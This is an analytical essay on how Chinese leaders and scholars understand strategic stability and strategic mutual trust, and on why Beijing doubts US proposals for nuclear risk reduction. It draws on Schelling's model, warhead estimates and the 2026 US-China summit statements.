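# Chinese Ideas of Strategic Stability and Doubts about US Proposals for Nuclear and AI Risk Reduction

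## The nuclear terms and the two countries' forces

Chinese and American specialists have discussed nuclear weapons with each other since the mid-1980s, much of the time in unofficial meetings. The Americans often ask why Beijing shows so little interest in the kinds of measures Washington and Moscow adopted during the Cold War, when they set up a hotline, told each other about missile launches and opened special centres for passing messages. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025) objects to the question's assumption that a theory drawn from US-Soviet experience holds everywhere. Wu, who teaches international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that China came to arms control as the weaker party, and that its leaders put building a force able to retaliate ahead of reassuring others.

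Despite this reluctance, China has taken some steps to reduce risk. It warned the United States and several other governments before it test-fired an intercontinental missile in September 2024. In 2026 it agreed to a channel with the United States for incidents involving AI, and to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. Much of the dispute is about what has to come first and what the words mean. American officials use "strategic stability" for a nuclear relationship in which neither side has much incentive to strike first or to race to build more weapons. Chinese leaders mostly use it for the health of the whole relationship between the two countries. The American meaning depends on a few terms from Cold War strategy.

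### Terms from Cold War strategy

A country has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. China's mobile missile launchers, for example, sit in tunnels scattered across mountain ranges, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think even a large nuclear power could not destroy them all. Two countries are in *mutual vulnerability* when each can retaliate no matter who strikes first, as the United States and the Soviet Union could for most of the Cold War. *Damage limitation* is the attempt to escape that condition by destroying an enemy's weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight. The planned American missile defence system, Golden Dome, is the example that worries Chinese strategists most now.

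*Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security* (Niu 2025) sets out the two classic parts of strategic stability in the narrow sense. *Crisis stability* exists when neither state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. It is absent when two countries keep their missiles in the open and each could destroy the other's by firing first. *Arms-race stability* exists when neither state has an incentive to build more weapons. It breaks down when one country adds interceptors, its rival adds warheads to get past them, and the first country then adds more interceptors.

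*Risk reduction* covers measures meant to prevent accidental or unintended war without limiting the size of forces. A hotline is the standard example. A *confidence-building measure* is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret, such as China's launch notice of September 2024. China did not give that notice to Japan or the Philippines. The two categories overlap, since a hotline also shows each government that the other takes the danger seriously.

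American usage is itself unsettled. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay, finds that strategists gave "stability" different meanings from the beginning and never agreed on one definition, although most tied it to mutual vulnerability. So Chinese officials who use the phrase "strategic stability" in their own way are not departing from a shared standard.

### Schelling's argument and the US-Soviet model

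Much of the theory behind the American question goes back to *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, in which the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could fall into a war because each feared that the other would attack out of fear. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to think this way, and the suspicion can keep growing.

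Schelling (1980) tests this with a small game in the version of the argument in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. If nobody attacks, each side gets 1. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. The rival also has a probability *P* of attacking irrationally, whatever its interests. Holding back is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so holding back is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, the threshold for *P* is also 0.5. If both states face a *P* below the threshold, neither chooses to attack. If either faces a *P* above it, that state attacks, and its rival, foreseeing this, attacks too.

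The spiral of suspicion does no work in this version. If both sides know the basic probabilities, fears about fears add nothing to them.

Two rivals' fears of attack can reinforce each other when their warning systems make mistakes. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence before it launches, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival sees the increased danger and accepts weaker evidence too. Depending on the numbers, this process either levels off or keeps escalating.

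The householder and the burglar could agree not to shoot if they could talk and each could check that the other understood. Neither would gain by cheating, provided the underlying danger was low and both knew it. Less intuitively, Schelling also recommends that a state weaken its own capacity for surprise attack. Let *Q* be the chance that a state's surprise attack would succeed. The state should want *Q* to stay below (1 − *P*)/*h*, and should want its rival to see this. If victory were worth twice as much as peace and *P* were 0.2, the ceiling would be 0.4. A state can even benefit from paying to improve its enemy's alarm system, because an enemy who knows that a surprise attack against it would not be worthwhile has less reason to fire first in self-defence. Schelling's 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005) presented such cooperation with an enemy as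 part of a serious military policy, not a renunciation of one.

The theory gave governments a reason for such measures, but a crisis prompted the first one. Proposals since 1958 for a direct line between Washington and Moscow had failed. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, attributes the change to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper on war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. Its main concern, close to Schelling's, was that "erroneous assessments" in a crisis could lead to a hasty and disproportionate response. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline proposal on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and a teletype link opened on 30 August.

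Later agreements added the rest of the model. A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents called on both sides to use the hotline to notify each other of missile launches and other military activities that might be misread. In 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, an idea that Hermann traces to a 1982 proposal by three US senators. According to Niu, staff at the centres send test messages every two hours so that the channel works when someone needs it.

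These devices have limits even between the countries that invented them. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the American and Soviet leaders exchanged twenty hotline messages. President Johnson used some of them to reassure Moscow that he too was restraining Israel. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used one to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Miller calls the hotline a conduit, and the messages sent through it can calm a crisis or make it worse.

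The comparison with Moscow also omits that the Soviet Union got limits on American capabilities as well as better communication. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences on both sides until President George W. Bush withdrew from it. Wu wants Washington to restrain its offensive and defensive programmes and accept mutual vulnerability with China, which is close to Schelling's advice about reducing one's own capacity for surprise attack. However, Soviet leaders agreed to the hotline nine years before the treaty, without waiting for limits on American defences.

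Neither Schelling nor American strategy ever relied on stability alone. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recalls a memorandum on the Berlin crisis that reached Kennedy in July 1961. In it, Schelling advised that if nuclear weapons had to be used, they should be used to raise the level of risk facing the Soviet leadership and so win a contest of nerve. He later considered how tactical nuclear weapons might be used in a coercive campaign against China. The essay criticizes these thinkers for wanting both reassurance and coercion and never reconciling the two. This history is relevant to Chinese officials deciding how seriously to take American talk of stability.

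### Warheads and silos

Schelling gave his warning-system model two identical sides, for simplicity. The American and Chinese forces are far from identical. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give these estimates for January 2026:

| | Deployed warheads | Stored warheads | Usable stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
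|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |

"Deployed" warheads here are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The usable US stockpile is about six times the size of China's, and Russia's is about seven times the size of China's. The gap in deployed warheads is far wider, although the figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is very uncertain and draws partly on private remarks by US officials.

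Even the American and Russian figures are less certain than they were. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range forces, expired in February 2026, and the official declarations that outsiders relied on ended with it. In March the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600, some 200 above the figure in the table. In May the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2026) gave the same Russian total as the yearbook, but this does not independently confirm the figure, because Kristensen and Korda publish their detailed estimates in the *Bulletin* and summarise them for the yearbook.

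China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. Wu cites estimates of about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, gives about 290 for 2019, so nearly all of the growth came after that year. Kristensen and colleagues estimated 620 in July 2026, no higher than the January figure.

The pace therefore seems to have slowed, and the Pentagon too has reported slower production, with the stockpile in the low 600s. It still expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would take about 75 to 95 new warheads a year, compared with an estimated 20 in 2025. Since 2023 the Pentagon's annual reports have left out an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. Such forecasts call for some caution because in 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and China did not come close to that number.

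Since 2020 China has built 320 silos for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles in three desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Another 30 silos for liquid-fuelled missiles, in mountains further east, bring the total to about 350. The number that hold missiles is disputed. The Pentagon judged in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues examined images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though they say it may have happened unobserved.

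The estimate reaches a stockpile above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The figure of 620 therefore depends on the Pentagon's assessment and on an assumption about missiles that nobody outside government has seen loaded into the silos.

The purpose of the buildup is disputed. Some American officials see a drive for parity. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, dates the decision on the size of the force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16 and attributes it mainly to fear that American weapons and missile defences could leave China unable to retaliate. The numbers do not prove either motive, but parity in warheads is a long way off, since even the abandoned projection of 1,500 would be less than half of the present US stockpile.

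### Who speaks for China

With so little official information, a good deal depends on which Chinese speaker one is listening to.

Xi's words carry the most authority. He chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the nuclear forces raise their alert level only on its orders. When Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the agreement committed the Chinese government politically, which no expert paper could do. But statements at this level tend to be short and general, as do the government's white papers. The November 2025 white paper repeats the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and describes the force as the minimum that national security requires, though no Chinese government has ever defined how large that minimum is.

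The Foreign Ministry's arms control department conducts official talks on these subjects and presents China's position at international conferences. The ministry is the best guide to declared policy and to what China might agree to negotiate, but a weaker guide to future forces, because its diplomats do not command missiles or decide how many to build.

Officers of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, presumably know much more but disclose less. Chinese officials have dismissed the Pentagon's reports as exaggerated, but the government has not denied that the silo fields exist and has done little to acknowledge them. Public military writing and reports of exercises show troops practising rapid launches, but not what Xi would order. In 2023 a purge removed the force's commander and political commissar, and officers from the navy and the air force replaced them.

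University experts such as Wu and Niu are the most informative sources, but what they say is the least binding. They publish under their own names and attend unofficial meetings, either Track 1.5, which brings officials and experts together, or Track 2, which is for unofficial experts only. (Track 1 means talks between officials.) *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) describes a Track 2 dialogue in July 2025 at which Chinese participants said that people in China now regard the existing arsenal as too small even for minimum deterrence. This fits the official line if the minimum has risen, but it is much franker.

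Such remarks are better evidence of how informed Chinese people reason than of what the state has decided. At another meeting, in Shanghai in March 2024, Chinese experts argued that a larger arsenal makes China less likely to adopt launch on warning, the practice of firing before incoming missiles land. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards that posture. Niu, who reports the experts' view, suggests that Beijing should state officially that the silos do not mean a shift to launch on warning.

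Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy quoted in Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*, believes that many top officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy. Foreigners also hear from a filtered group, because Chinese scholars need approvals to attend international exchanges. Niu complains that the number of approvals required has multiplied over the past decade.

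## What Chinese leaders and scholars mean by strategic stability

The Chinese experts whom Americans meet at Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues mostly use "strategic stability" as Americans do, but China's leaders and many of its diplomats use the term more broadly. An American who has talked only to the experts could easily conclude that the two governments mean the same thing by it.

### Two schools of scholars

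In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms control expert sorts his colleagues into two schools. He is evidently Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua University, because he places himself in one school and cites Li's textbook for its approach.

Men Honghua, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, represents what Li calls the holistic school. Men and his collaborators understand strategic stability as the stability of relations among states as a whole, which depends on many factors besides nuclear weapons. Li thinks this view has wide influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. Anyone who holds it will doubt that two governments can settle nuclear questions by discussing nuclear weapons alone, so Chinese participants often add general political topics to the agenda of a nuclear dialogue.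 This can follow from a sincere belief in the holistic view, although American delegates may see it as evasion, and sometimes it may be.

Li puts himself and the military scholar Lu Yin in a reductionist school, which defines strategic stability narrowly as a situation with little incentive to launch a nuclear attack or to race for more weapons. These scholars study nuclear strategy and often attend the dialogues, but Li concedes that their academic influence is smaller.

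Chinese writing has its own emphasis even when it uses "strategic stability" in the narrow sense. David Logan of the Fletcher School at Tufts University reviewed a large body of Chinese-language sources and found that they name four pillars of strategic stability, including mutual vulnerability, while American strategists usually name two, crisis stability and arms-race stability. If mutual vulnerability is part of the definition, an American attempt to escape it counts as a departure from stability even when there is no arms race and no crisis is near.

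According to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), Chinese authors also describe the relationship with the United States as one of "asymmetric strategic stability," meaning that the two sides' capabilities are unequal but neither can prevent the other from retaliating. Li, writing after the announcement of Golden Dome, is more doubtful. He thinks the two countries could maintain asymmetric stability if Washington accepted that China can retaliate and gave up trying to limit the damage from retaliation, but in his view Washington has done neither.

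### What the leaders mean

Zhao (2024) argues in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that China's political leaders have never accepted the Western definition of strategic stability, although many Chinese nuclear experts largely have. Leaders use the term for the overall stability of a relationship between two states. With the United States, this means above all that Washington should accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist with it peacefully and respect what Beijing calls its core interests, including Taiwan. Because Zhao finds the term so confusing, he instead writes "political stability" for the leaders' meaning and "nuclear stability" for the narrower Western one.

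This confusion can hinder talks between the two governments. In November 2021, after a video summit between Xi and Biden, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan announced that the two leaders had agreed to look at beginning a discussion on strategic stability. Nearly three years later, Zhao saw little progress in official talks, and Chinese officials were saying ever more clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking up nuclear issues. Xi and Biden may have agreed to discuss different things.

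Zhao also describes a connection between the two kinds of stability that would be unexpected under American theory. He argues that Chinese leaders see a stronger arsenal as a way to make the United States, which they usually call a "strong enemy", accept a peaceful and stable relationship. By this reasoning, a rapid build-up of warheads could help produce stability, even though it is a sign that stability in the narrow sense has failed.

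Zhao quotes Xi's 2016 description of nuclear weapons as a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status, and cites a 2020 military textbook's claim that strategic deterrence can sometimes achieve political goals directly. These texts show that Chinese leaders and officers see political value in nuclear weapons, but not what definition of stability Xi would accept. The best public source for that is a statement he signed with the Russian president.

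### The 2016 statement with Russia

On 25 June 2016 Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a joint statement on strengthening global strategic stability, which their governments then sent to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter, 8 July 2016, from China and the Russian Federation*, 2016). In the Chinese text (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2016), the presidents object that other countries habitually treat strategic stability as a purely military concept about nuclear weapons. They want others to see it as a state of international relations, and they attach two kinds of conditions to it.

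The political conditions are that all states and groups of states should follow international law and the UN Charter on the use of force and coercive measures, respect the legitimate interests of everyone involved in dealing with regional conflicts, and stay out of other countries' politics.

The military conditions require states to keep their forces at the lowest level that national security allows and to settle differences through dialogue. States should also avoid military programmes, and new or enlarged alliances, that others could see as a threat and would have to counter to restore the balance.

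Xi and Putin's definition is much broader than the American one. It covers every state rather than two nuclear-armed rivals, and even an alliance with no nuclear weapons can violate it. China Daily's *Global strategic stability* (2016), a short gloss for English readers, described the concept centred on nuclear deterrence as out of date. But the narrow sense remains part of the wider one, since the worry about programmes that force others to respond is the familiar worry about arms races, extended to conventional forces and alliances.

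The test for a violation is weak because it depends on whether some other state could feel threatened. The presidents presumably had NATO and American missile defences in mind, but American officials regard China's new desert silos as a threat, so by the same test the silos are destabilising too. The presidents also did not define the lowest level of forces that security requires. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 broke the political conditions on any ordinary reading, yet Xi and Putin signed another statement in May 2025. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) invokes the spirit of the earlier ones.

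Shinji Yamaguchi, a China specialist at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, counts three China-Russia joint statements on strategic stability, from 2016, 2019 and 2025. In *中ロ「戦略的安定に関する共同声明」について* (2025), a commentary on the latest one, he contrasts them with the military and technical American concept and notes that China's approach partly resembles the old Soviet one. The Soviet precedent is mildly encouraging for Washington because it shows that a government with a broad idea of stability can still sign a text about weapons. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) traces the first use of "strategic stability" agreed by both superpowers to a US-Soviet joint statement of June 1990, whose title linked the phrase to negotiations on nuclear and space arms.

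### The formula of 2026

Xi introduced the phrase "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout of their talks on 14 May, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he described it as guidance for "the next three years and beyond". He named four kinds of stability: positive stability based mainly on cooperation, healthy stability with limits on competition, constant stability with manageable differences, and lasting stability with "expectable peace". He also called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. He said the relationship would be stable overall if they handled the issue well, but that otherwise they would have clashes and even conflicts.

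Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a longer explanation the next day, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He said that the relationship should not be like a roller coaster, and that war between the two countries would have consequences nobody could bear. His "bottom line" was that both sides must abide by the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, which deal largely with Taiwan, and must respect each other's social systems, development paths, core interests and right to development. This is very close to what Zhao had described two years earlier as the leaders' idea of political stability. Wang added nothing about either country's nuclear forces.

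The wording matters because the phrase is what Clarke (2026) calls a *tifa*, an authoritative formulation that the Communist Party uses to convey its leader's priorities and assessments. It is more modest than earlier ones. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* compares it with the "constructive strategic partnership" of 1997 and the "new type of major-country relations" of 2013, and notes that Beijing tends to use words like "constructive" and "stable" for strained relationships, such as those with the European Union and Japan.

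On 17 May the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) repeated Xi's phrase almost unchanged but left out his four kinds of stability and Wang's bottom line. It added that "fairness and reciprocity" should be the basis of the relationship. That wording does not appear in the Chinese accounts from May, and it suits an administration whose main complaints are about trade. Most of the fact sheet concerns trade, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods.

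Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' readouts and calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Even so, Yu (2026), in *Between Beijing and Washington, how long can ‘constructive strategic stability’ last?*, points out that the two governments had gone years without a shared public description of their relationship.

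By September the two sides had merged part of their wording. At the White House on the 24th, Xi called for a relationship with "cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences, and promises of peace", as translated in Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). The four items match those of May, and "promises of peace" is probably a new translation of the phrase that officials had rendered as "expectable peace". A day later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), the two presidents agreed to base the relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The White House had used "fairness" and "reciprocity" in May. "Respect" recalls Wang's bottom line, though the presidents did not say what each side must respect.

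The formula commits neither side to anything on nuclear forces. None of these texts provides for limits, notifications or inspections, or even acknowledges that each country can retaliate against the other. Xinhua's *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026), a commentary from the September visit, explains the phrase in terms of trade and AI. In *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente* (2026), Da Wei, who directs a security studies centre at Tsinghua, writes that the phrase "does not refer to nuclear détente" and instead suggests a new equilibrium between the two countries.

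Trump told reporters on the flight home from Beijing that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and had a very positive response, but Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, quotes him as adding, "I don't want to say anybody committed". When he met Xi at the White House in September, he called for three-way arms control talks, according to a White House account reported in Sputnik's *Trump Advocates Arms Control Talks With China and Russia* (2026). Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention this. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that his administration was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The phrase "strategic stability" then appeared in a nuclear setting in November, when Xi, Trump and Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's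 *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement.

Beijing also still uses the narrow, nuclear sense. On 20 May, six days after Xi presented the formula to Trump, Xi and Putin called Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability" (*Putin and Xi Say Trump's Plan for 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense System*, 2026). Xi seems to use the broad sense to describe relations with Washington and a sense much closer to the narrow one to criticise American weapons. Zhao's claim that Chinese leaders never accepted the narrow definition is therefore too strong if it means that they never reason in its terms, but it is more plausible if it means that they do not accept it as the measure of the whole relationship.

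Sceptics suspect that the formula is a tactic. The Jamestown Foundation argues that it allows Beijing to present any future US tariff, export control or arms sale to Taiwan as a breach of stability. Wang's bottom line supports this reading, since it lists things to respect and Beijing could accuse Washington of violating any of them. A writer in War on the Rocks goes further and argues that the formula fits a doctrine of protracted war, in which the weaker side calms relations with a stronger adversary while it builds up its position. This is harder to establish, because a state that simply wanted a decade of calmer relations would talk in much the same way.

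### Two test cases

The two schools' definitions come apart most clearly in cases where politics and weapons point in opposite directions.

Two friendly states might keep their missiles in the open, where either could destroy the other's in a surprise attack. The holistic school would call this relationship stable because the two rarely quarrel and expect to settle their disputes. Under the reductionist definition it is unstable, because in a crisis each would have a reason to fire first. *A Precarious Triangle* (Schoff and Li 2017) describes a workshop at which American, Chinese and Japanese experts agreed that strategic stability applies only to countries with a plausible path to conflict, and so not to the United States and Britain. On that view, the reductionist definition would apply to the two friendly states only if conflict between them were plausible.

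The United States and China were fairly close to this case in the 1980s. Relations were good, and China's few long-range missiles were unlikely to survive an attack, while the US force was secure. China protected its missiles by keeping their number secret and later by making them mobile. Its planners apparently did not think good relations with Washington were enough, though they also had to consider the Soviet Union.

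A reductionist would call the relationship between two hostile states with secure arsenals, like the Cold War superpowers, stable as long as neither side expects new interceptors to make its missiles useless, since that fear would start an arms race. The holistic school considers the relationship unstable whatever weapons the two states have. The relationship also doesn't meet Wang's bottom line, because neither state accepts the other's political system.

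Schelling's model helps show what each school relies on. In the model, a state has no reason to attack as long as *Q*, its chance of success, is below (1 − *P*)/*h*. Good relations lower *P*, the chance of an irrational attack by the rival, and *h*, the value of victory compared with peace, while secure arsenals lower *Q*. Suppose two friendly states value victory half as much as peace and *P* is 0.01. The limit on *Q* is then 1.98, and since no probability exceeds 1, neither state would attack even if it were certain to succeed. If the friendship breaks down, raising *h* to 2 and *P* to 0.2, the limit falls to 0.4, and a state with a 90 per cent chance of disarming its rival has a reason to strike.

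Secure arsenals would have prevented this by keeping *Q* at, say, 0.1. But they do not protect against every political change. If fear raises *P* to 0.9, the ceiling drops to 0.05, so even a 10 per cent chance of success makes an attack worthwhile.

The reductionists have the stronger argument about timing, since friendly relations can collapse in months and a survivable force takes years to build. The holistic school can answer that political hostility leads governments to the dangerous values of *P*, so it makes sense to deal with the hostility first. Chinese officials who want trust before technical measures reason this way.

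### The fear of emboldening China

Li reports that Americans disagree about whether to accept China's ability to retaliate. Some think Washington has no choice. Others want to cancel it out, or reduce it to an acceptable level, through damage limitation. Among other arguments, they cite the *stability-instability paradox*. When two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, the one with stronger conventional forces in a region may feel freer to use them. If Washington openly accepted mutual vulnerability, Beijing might conclude that the United States would hold back in a war over Taiwan or over the islands that Japan administers in the East China Sea.

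Japan shares this worry. At the workshop that Schoff and Li describe, a few Japanese participants granted that some mutual vulnerability might be unavoidable, but they feared it could grow until it deterred any American use of nuclear weapons in the region. Japanese experts already saw the conventional balance shifting towards China.

A Chinese participant replied that China does not think of using nuclear weapons regionally. Its targets in the region would be countries without nuclear weapons, and a nuclear attack on them would break its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. On this view, nuclear weapons should play no part in disputes with US allies. This offers some reassurance about nuclear threats but does not address the paradox, which is about a conventional attack shielded by a nuclear stalemate.

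The more common Chinese reply is that Washington contradicts itself by asking to discuss strategic stability while it builds defences against Chinese retaliation. Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese analyst whom Li cites, notes that with Golden Dome the United States has for the first time publicly aimed its strategic missile defences at peer or near-peer competitors. Li thinks the Chinese see this as openly abandoning strategic stability.

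The history partly supports this complaint. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his government asked the organisers of a US-China arms control conference in California to take strategic stability off the agenda. In 2010 the Pentagon made strategic stability with China an explicit goal but did not define it. A later dialogue report by Pacific Forum (2019) describes Chinese participants growing comfortable with the term just as the Americans hinted that their government might drop it. Liu Chong, of a Beijing think tank, had a different complaint after another unofficial meeting. According to Yuan's summary in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, the Americans seemed to believe that stability could last only if the existing balance of power did not change. Chinese scholars reject this because the existing balance leaves their country's deterrent in doubt.

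Whether Americans are inconsistent is a separate question from whether China would become bolder. An American who wants damage limitation because of the paradox is consistent, and Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, reports that Washington defends damage limitation as a rational aim for a country with superior forces. Zhao's earlier argument also gives the American worry some support, because if Chinese leaders expect a larger arsenal to make the United States respect their core interests, they expect it to do more than deter a nuclear attack.

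The paradox does not justify silence about a vulnerability that already exists. Any Chinese boldness would come from China's ability to retaliate, which its leaders can judge whether or not an American president mentions it. In *Engaging China*, Perkovich proposes that Washington acknowledge mutual vulnerability as a fact, to show goodwill while it keeps inviting China to talk. Whether Washington should spend money trying to reduce that vulnerability is a harder question. An acknowledgement would mean little to Beijing if the United States kept deploying more missile interceptors.

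Li mentions one Chinese explanation for the contradiction, which is that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often favour strategic stability but cannot stop the people who decide on weapons from abandoning it. He concludes from this that China needs to make its own deterrent more credible.

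## Strategic mutual trust, and why China puts it first

If the Americans who favour strategic stability cannot constrain those who decide on weapons, a Chinese official has good reason to ask what the US government intends before agreeing to hotlines or launch notices. The Chinese term for confidence about those intentions is 战略互信 (*zhanlüe huxin*), "strategic mutual trust".

### What the term covers

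Presidents Hu Jintao and Barack Obama gave strategic mutual trust its own heading in their joint statement, issued in Beijing in November 2009. The heading is 建立和深化双边战略互信 in China Daily's bilingual text, but the official American version, the Obama administration's *Joint Statement* (2009), translates it as "Building and Deepening Bilateral Strategic Trust", without "mutual". The section is mostly political. China promised to develop peacefully, the United States welcomed a strong and prosperous China, and both agreed that respecting each other's core interests was "extremely important". A separate paragraph covered Taiwan. On nuclear weapons, the presidents only repeated a 1998 promise not to target each other, which neither side could verify.

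So Washington once agreed to much of the Chinese position, though apparently without enthusiasm. A paper from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes a "long and tough" negotiation during the visit.

A month later a Chinese vice foreign minister explained the term at a US-China conference on arms control. *Remarks by Vice Foreign Minister Li Jinzhang* (2009) calls strategic mutual trust "the precondition and foundation for a partnership". To build it, he wanted the two governments to look beyond their ideological differences, accommodate each other's core interests and major concerns, and take a calm view of each other's development. He then proposed joint work on many issues, including the nuclear test ban treaty, North Korea, Iran, nuclear terrorism and outer space. He proposed no measures on the two countries' own nuclear forces.

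Strategic mutual trust is confidence in another government's basic political intentions. Predictability requires less, since American officials can predict that Beijing will protest the next arms sale to Taiwan without trusting its intentions. If China notifies them of a missile test, they learn when and where the missile will fly, but not why China is building more missiles. Verification is a substitute for trust, because an inspector who counts missiles does not have to believe what the host says about them.

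A joint commission of the University of Southern California and Peking University defines trust more broadly in its report on building trust between the two countries. It divides trust into three parts: knowing that the other side means well, that it can keep its promises and that its behaviour is predictable. The commission argues that communication helps with all three. By this definition, a hotline or a regular exchange of notices could itself create some trust, and much of the disagreement between Beijing and Washington is about whether that is true.

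Chinese officials were once closer to the commission's view. China's 1998 defence white paper called for security "based on mutual trust and common interests" and for promoting trust through dialogue. In *China's Position Paper on the New Security Concept* (2002), the Foreign Ministry defined mutual trust partly as an end to suspicion and Cold War thinking, and partly as "mutual briefings on each other's security and defense policies and major operations". Most American officials would call such briefings a confidence-building measure. The ministry also cited with pride an agreement on military confidence-building along China's borders with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan.

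The phrase has stayed in use. In their 2011 joint statement, the United States and China promised to "nurture and deepen" strategic trust (Beijing Review, 2011), and a Chinese list of results from a 2016 summit included a promise to enhance it ("The World and Japan" Database, 2016). In November 2023 Chinese diplomats again urged the United States to "increase strategic mutual trust", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023). China has also used the phrase with friendlier partners, for instance in a China-EU summit statement, so its appearance in a communiqué proves little unless Beijing also refuses to do something because trust is missing.

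### The argument for trust first

Chinese officials rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but its steps are fairly clear from their statements. In their view, crises have political causes, so the Foreign Ministry urges governments to "eliminate the root causes of crises". The most dangerous cause between China and the United States is Taiwan. Technical measures do not address these causes. A hotline does not stop an arms sale, and Beijing cannot learn from a launch notice whether Washington accepts Communist Party rule. On this reasoning, the two governments should address core interests before technical measures.

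Many Americans would accept everything except the last sentence, which doesn't follow from the rest. A smoke alarm doesn't fix faulty wiring, but it makes sense to install one before the wiring is repaired. To show that technical measures should wait, a Chinese official must also argue that measures adopted without trust will fail or do harm.

That claim has some merit. A government frightened enough to act on weak warnings, as in Schelling's model, may also take a reassuring message for a trick, so a channel could be least useful in the very crisis the two sides built it for. Zhao thinks it is getting harder to keep the nuclear relationship stable while the political rivalry worsens, and he wants both governments to address the underlying political issues.

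But he also recommends that Beijing study internally how it wants to be reassured, which suggests that it has not worked this out. This is a serious weakness in the trust-first position. Nobody has said how much respect for core interests would be enough, or who would decide, so Beijing can always conclude that the condition has not been met.

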